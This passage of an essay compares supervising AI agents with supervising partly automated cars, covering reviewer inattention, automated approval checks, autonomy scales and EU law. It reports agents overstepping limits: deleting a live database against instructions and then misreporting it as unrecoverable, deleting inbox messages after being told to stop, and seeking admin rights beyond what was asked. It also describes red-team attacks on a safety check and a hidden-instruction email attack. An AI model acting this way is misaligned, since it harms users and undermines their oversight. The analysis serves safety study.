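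In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude, only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible. An AI model classified the actions, and Anthropic could not always tell whether an action was real or part of a test.

People who review an agent's finished work can miss defects and still feel confident in it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers completed short Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks, which the programmers had been told covered only basic functions. They missed 43 of 71 such defects, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

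Programming skill helped, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Seeing the agent fail seemed to help only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but the results suggest that users of more reliable agents, like drivers of more reliable cars, will see fewer failures that remind them to check.

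### Agents that destroyed data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. Although he had repeatedly told the agent to make no changes without permission, it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him that the data could not be restored, but he was able to recover it.

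Yan describes a more recent case in which an AI safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox and kept going when she told it to stop. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that deleted shared branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and another that tried to change the structure of a live database.

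These cases became public because the people affected or the maker described them, so they can't show how often agents destroy data. They do show that telling an agent to seek approval is different from having software require it. Lemkin and the researcher had both told their agents to get consent before each action, but those instructions were only text in the agents' input, and no software enforced them. Tesla's written rule about keeping hands on the wheel had the same weakness.

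An enforced prompt would have given both of them a chance to refuse, though after 50 earlier prompts they might have clicked through it. An automated check might have done better. Anthropic reports that auto mode stopped one of the company's agents from shutting down processes across about 2,000 parts of a computing cluster and deleting training jobs that were using hundreds of processors. Anthropic chose that example and has not published a matching list of what the check let through.

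Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Then an agent working on a new feature cannot reach the live data, even if no one is reading its requests.

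## Which lessons carry over to AI agents?

The lessons about human attention should carry over to AI agents better than the lessons about the technology, because the people who supervise agents have the same limits as drivers. Agents themselves are easier to restrict than cars, and their mistakes are often easier to reverse. For example, Replit could keep its agent away from live databases, whereas a carmaker cannot keep every stopped fire engine off the road.

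Missy Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs in the Card Sound Road case, compared self-driving software with chatbots in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, 2023). She wrote that both rely on statistical guesses, so they fail in ways that are hard to predict, and that both need regular updates as the world changes. The difference was that "a language model may give you nonsense, a self-driving car can kill you". That gap has narrowed now that language models run commands and send email. Cummings opposed banning or even pausing AI, but she wanted agencies to set operating boundaries and issue permits.

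### People watch agents much as they watch cars

Others have also compared the attention of drivers and AI users. The Irish Times' *The very human problem with not-quite-self-driving cars* (2024) warned that drivers' complacency in partly automated cars matters for coders and doctors who use AI "co-pilots". *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, uses Tesla as a case study of people trusting a system despite contrary evidence.

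Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, go further. They extend Bainbridge's argument about fading skills to people who supervise agents, and describe how poor supervision could make the agents worse:

1. Tired users approve plans without reading them carefully.
2. The developer treats these approvals as signs of success and trains the next version on them.
3. The next version learns to produce confident plans that are easy to skim.
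4. Users read those plans even less carefully.

Mitchell and colleagues describe this loop as possible but have not measured it. Carmakers could have a similar problem if they count a driver's silence as approval of what the car did, since drivers who are looking away stay silent too.

A common reply is that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks the person to authorise an action. Still, there are some signs of adaptation. Experienced users of Claude Code approve more actions automatically and also interrupt the agent more often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes this as a change in the form of oversight rather than its disappearance.

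Attention also fades during manual work. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), Cummings describes a study in which people drove a simulator themselves for four hours. Their brain activity dropped after about 20 minutes on average. A developer who checks everything by hand will tire too, so a fair comparison would set automated approval against a reviewer who gets tired.

A person can run several agents at once, and in that respect agents are harder to supervise than cars. If five agents each ask for approval every two minutes, a request arrives every 24 seconds on average. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this problem "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin long before anything visibly fails.

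### Defaults, and releases that combine

Defaults may matter even more for agents than for cars, because one administrator can set them for a whole company. Anthropic reports that Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. But a default protects people only if they leave it on. While Claude Code still asked for approval by default, 62% of users had at some point skipped the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A cautious default that interrupts constantly may therefore protect fewer people than a slightly looser one.

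Small releases can also create risks in combination. Suppose an assistant becomes able to read a user's email in March and to send email in June. After June, a stranger can send the user a message with hidden instructions telling the assistant to forward private correspondence. Neither release looks especially dangerous alone, so a reviewer would have to test them together to find the problem. Waymo's school-bus fault arose similarly, from the combination of a new prediction method and an old rule.

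Gradual release has a good defence here, though. Anthropic offered auto mode as an option for five months before making it the default, and paid outside companies to attack it during that time. It gave large business customers longer so their administrators could review the change. Many of an agent's mistakes also fall on the person or company that chose to use it, whereas a supervised car puts everyone nearby at risk.

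### Where agents are easier to supervise

The clearest advantage of supervising an AI agent is having more time to respond. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a blog series about Bainbridge's paper, cautions that some of her advice was for industrial plants, where an operator may have only seconds to prevent an accident. A developer can leave an agent's request waiting for an hour. Users can also undo many of an agent's actions, and fewer than one in a hundred actions in Anthropic's sample looked irreversible.

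But people can undo a mistake only if they notice it. A car crash is obvious, while an agent may copy a password to the wrong place without anybody finding out for months. Some mistakes also spread beyond the user's control. When an upload to an internal drive failed, one of Anthropic's own agents tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt, but if it had succeeded, deleting the page would not have removed any copies that other people had made.

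A second AI can check an agent's actions, a safeguard with no close equivalent in cars. The nearest is automatic emergency braking, which missed the same stopped cars as the main system in the two Ford crashes. Checking an agent is easier because the second AI can examine a command before it runs. Developers can also strengthen the check by attacking it. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode over two weeks, and the share of its attacks that the check missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes.

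But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of getting through, three attempts would give about a 20% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.93³). Claude Code limits the number of attempts by returning to manual approval after repeated blocks, but this leaves the next decision to a person who may be approving by reflex. Apollo designed its attacks to defeat the check, so the miss rate in ordinary use may be quite different.

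People also examine plans more critically than they examine commands. One plan takes less effort to review than 50 commands, so reviewing plans is a good use of a supervisor's limited attention. But it helps only if the agent follows the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its actions.

### Where agents are harder to supervise

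An agent has no fixed operating domain. It works in whatever systems its user connects it to, which may be a spreadsheet today and a payroll system tomorrow. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a general office assistant that staff in a personnel department start using to compare job candidates, although nobody decided to deploy it for recruitment.

Agents also change so quickly that test results go out of date. OpenAI had replaced the automated check that Trajectory Labs tested by the time Anthropic published the results, three weeks later.

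The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more relaxed about this kind of change. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming anything like a separate species. According to a summary by the Austin ML Journal Club (*AI as Normal Technology*, 2025), they want developers to treat safety like cybersecurity, as a continuous search for specific weaknesses. That supports gradual release, since developers find many weaknesses only when people use a product.

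Yet both have also co-written a proposal to measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026). An agent that completes 90% of its tasks may always fail at the same kind of task, so its user can learn to do that kind by hand. Another agent with the same accuracy may fail one time in ten at everything, so its user has to check all its work. Cummings points out that a language model can answer the same question differently each time, which puts many agents closer to the second case. Users still have to watch for predictable faults, as the Mountain View crash showed.

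AI agents are also more exposed to deliberate attacks than driver assistance is. Few people on the road are trying to trick a car's software, but an agent reads web pages and messages that anyone can write. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear users down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

### Is the comparison with tired reviewers fair?

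Anthropic's main evidence for automated approval is that its check stopped far more dangerous commands than human testers did. A critic could object that the old design helped make people inattentive. Claude Code constantly asked for approval, and nearly all the requests were harmless, so people learned to say yes. On this view, Anthropic measured a habit that its own design had encouraged, then used it as a reason to stop asking.

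The objection is partly right, since testers got worse as they saw more prompts. But the check far outperformed them even early in a session, so it would still have done much better if nobody had tired. Some testers may have learned the habit from other tools before the study began. Yan's participants did much better with fewer and plainer requests, so better prompts might narrow the gap.

It follows that Anthropic left out an important alternative, in which software handles routine actions and people decide on the few they could not undo. This doesn't mean users should go back to approving every command, since a company choosing a default now must choose for the users it has, whatever made them inattentive. A fair test would randomly assign users to four designs and plant the same fake dangerous commands in each.

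| Design | Who decides on routine actions | Who decides on irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts for everything | User | User |
| Prompts for irreversible actions only | Agent | User |
| Automated check only | Check | Check |
| Check, plus prompts for irreversible actions | Check | Check, then user |

The fourth design would probably do best if the prompts stayed rare. It might do no better than the third if people approved these prompts by reflex too, or if the software often failed to recognise irreversible actions.

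The objection is stronger when applied to responsibility. If real users approve dangerous commands anywhere near as readily as Anthropic's testers did, their clicks are poor evidence of an informed decision. The figures that support removing the prompt also weaken the case for blaming users who approve a dangerous command.

### Levels of autonomy for agents

Several researchers have proposed levels of autonomy for AI agents, similar to the SAE levels for cars. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role.

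| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Clears obstacles and signs off important actions |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can only switch the agent off |

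Their central claim is that autonomy is a design choice. A very capable agent can still work at level 1 if its developer wants it to, so a better model does not by itself justify asking the user fewer questions. They also propose certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. An outside body would test the agent before issuing one, and the developer would have to renew it after changing the agent's tools, model or environment.

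SAE International says no test can establish a car's level from outside, but Feng and colleagues suggest a test for agents. A tester first runs the agent without help, then adds more help in each round until it completes enough of its tasks. The agent's level depends on the least help it needs to do so. One weakness is that an incompetent agent needs a lot of help, so it could get a low level even if it never asks before acting.

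*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels and cites SAE's scale as proof that such levels can anchor regulation. The car record is less encouraging, because Tesla dropped the lane-change confirmation without leaving SAE Level 2. Similarly, an approver at level 4 of the agent scale may choose which actions need approval, so an agent could go from asking about most actions to asking about almost none while staying at level 4.

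*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) draws a more useful line, between its levels A2 and A3. At A2, the agent needs human approval or equivalent outside confirmation before any action with real consequences, while at A3 it acts alone within set limits. Moving from A2 to A3 is the same change as moving from step 3 to step 4 of the lane change.

Scales of autonomy don't measure danger. *Tech History*, a blog post on keeping humans in the loop, quotes Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, as saying that higher SAE levels mean more automation but "they might not be safer". Similarly, an AI agent that acts alone on a copy of a spreadsheet is more autonomous but less worrying than one that asks permission before each bank transfer.

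### How EU law treats an agent that changes

The EU's AI Act puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples such as sorting job applications, credit scoring and safety components in critical infrastructure. The list does not include ordinary coding or office work.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, override them and stop them safely. It doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so it leaves room for automated approval. The level of oversight must match the risks and the system's autonomy.

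Oversight must also cover foreseeable misuse, a term that NHTSA used against Autopilot. The Act's definition, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes misuse that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour". Approving requests without reading them arguably qualifies. Article 14 mainly requires that supervisors be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on AI. This is a weak safeguard because, in Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who knew of problems with agents reviewed less closely than those who did not.

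An update to a high-risk system can also trigger a fresh review. Suppose a company sells an agent that proposes which job applicants to reject, and a recruiter confirms each rejection. The company then sends an update that lets the agent reject people by itself. The AI Act treats this as a "substantial modification" if two things are true:

1. The company did not plan for the change in its original conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets the Act's requirements.
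2. The change affects whether the system meets those requirements, or alters the purpose for which the company assessed it.

The update would probably count, because human oversight is one of the requirements. Schnurr includes changes to oversight among those that can alter a system's risks. The company would then need a new assessment. If a customer made the change instead, the customer would become the system's legal provider, with a provider's duties.

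The company could avoid a second assessment by planning for automatic rejections in the first, since Schnurr notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. It could also split the change into updates too small to count as substantial modifications. Schnurr suggests that regulators could periodically review whether several small updates add up to one, which would address the moving-baseline problem in vehicle rules. Schnurr also defends frequent updates as a normal part of building AI and warns that too strict a rule would discourage companies from improving their systems. Apple and Microsoft are among the companies that supported the series that published the paper, but they are not responsible for its contents.

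General-purpose agents usually have no original assessment to compare an update with, which is a more basic problem. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the EU AI Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. It advises providers to start by listing every external action the agent can take, the data and systems it connects to, and the people it affects. This would be sensible for other agents too.

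The high-risk rules do not apply yet because the EU postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new dates, and the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* gives the date for product liability.

| Law | When it applies |
|---|---|
| AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, AI in products already under EU safety law | From 2 August 2028 |
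| Product Liability Directive | To products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

### Who pays when an agent causes a loss?

Under the Product Liability Directive, people harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that its maker was negligent. The directive covers software, including updates. According to DataGuidance, the law treats a product as newly placed on the market if an update substantially modifies it.

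Makers can often defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered a defect when they sold the product. Product Law Perspective (2026) explains that this defence is unavailable for defects caused by software updates within the maker's control, or by the maker's failure to send an update needed for safety. This rule suits products that keep changing better than Florida's focus on the date of manufacture, which Tesla relied on in the Benavides case.

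But the directive suits cars better than agents. As ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out, the directive makes a company that sells an agent under its own brand liable for harm to people but not for lost money. It also excludes the loss of data used for professional purposes. It would therefore not cover the deletion of a company database, one of the best-known kinds of agent accident.

Contracts often decide who bears such losses. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan makes the customer bear losses caused by its AI agent. Makers cannot use contract terms to escape liability under the directive, but it doesn't cover the financial losses that agents are most likely to cause.

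Terms of use do less to limit a provider's obligations under the AI Act. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a provider that bans high-risk uses in its terms but promotes its product for them still falls under the high-risk rules in the Commission's draft guidelines.

The EU had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, but the Commission withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers are split over whether to bring such rules back. A Green member argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." That is a good reply to the idea that innovation excuses defects, but an agent, unlike a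 charger, follows instructions, and its user may share the blame for what they asked it to do and the access they gave it.

### Which remedies from cars would work?

**Bounded domains** look the most promising because they work even when nobody is paying attention. A company can limit an agent more precisely than Ford could limit a car with a map, since an agent without the password to a database cannot delete it. Anthropic's check also has some fixed limits. It is designed never to approve sending secrets outside, so a user who wants to do that has to run the command personally or leave auto mode. But agents need access to be useful, and they may try to widen it. When someone at Anthropic asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing, it sought a role with full administrative control. Agents therefore must not have the power to grant access.

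**Testing supervision before release** is much easier for agents than for cars. With about a thousand testers, Anthropic could measure, to within about two percentage points, how often people stopped a dangerous command. Tesla would need hundreds of thousands of cars to detect a 10% change in crashes. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that companies continue the tests after release by planting known errors in an agent's work and giving reviewers a break when they miss one. They admit that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the results. Reviewers might also learn to spot planted errors without getting better at spotting real ones.

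**Review against a fixed baseline** would catch losses that an average score hides. After Anthropic strengthened its check, Apollo found that the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. That trade is worth making once, but if ten updates in a row each lost another 2%, the check would miss about 18% of the attacks it originally stopped (1 − 0.98¹⁰), even if its overall score kept improving. Developers would have to keep the original tests and add new ones whenever the agent gained an ability. The certificates that Feng and colleagues propose could have the same gap as vehicle approvals, because they would allow faster renewal after minor updates.

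**Incident reporting** needs a measure of use as well as a count of failures, and NHTSA's crash reports lack the measure of use. Agent makers could report how many actions their agents took under each approval setting. They would also need a sensible threshold for which incidents to report. At Gusto, the check blocked something in about 10% of sessions, and a regulator could not read a report on each of those sessions. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, and serious harm to property or the environment, among other things. It isn't clear whether a deleted customer database would count as harm to property.

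**An independent investigator** could examine agent failures as the NTSB examines crashes. Cummings recalls that when she flew F-18 fighters, about one person a month died because of problems between pilots and automation. Aviation has become much safer since then, and careful investigation is one likely reason. An investigator of agents would need the raw record of each action, because an agent's own account can be wrong, as it was in the Replit case. Those records may contain customers' secrets, so the investigator would need strict confidentiality rules. It would also need more influence than the NTSB, whose advice Tesla left unanswered for years.

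**Liability that moves with authority** would make an agent's maker responsible for actions its software approved without asking the user. Mercedes could promise to accept similar responsibility for Drive Pilot because it tightly limited where Drive Pilot could be used. An agent's maker would probably need limits too, such as a cap on losses and a list of covered systems. Users would remain responsible for what they told the agent to do.

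This remedy could backfire if it covered only automated approval. A maker could avoid liability by bringing back the constant prompts, even though its own evidence suggested people would approve them by reflex. To prevent that, courts would have to treat reflexive approval as foreseeable misuse and hold the maker partly responsible for it too.
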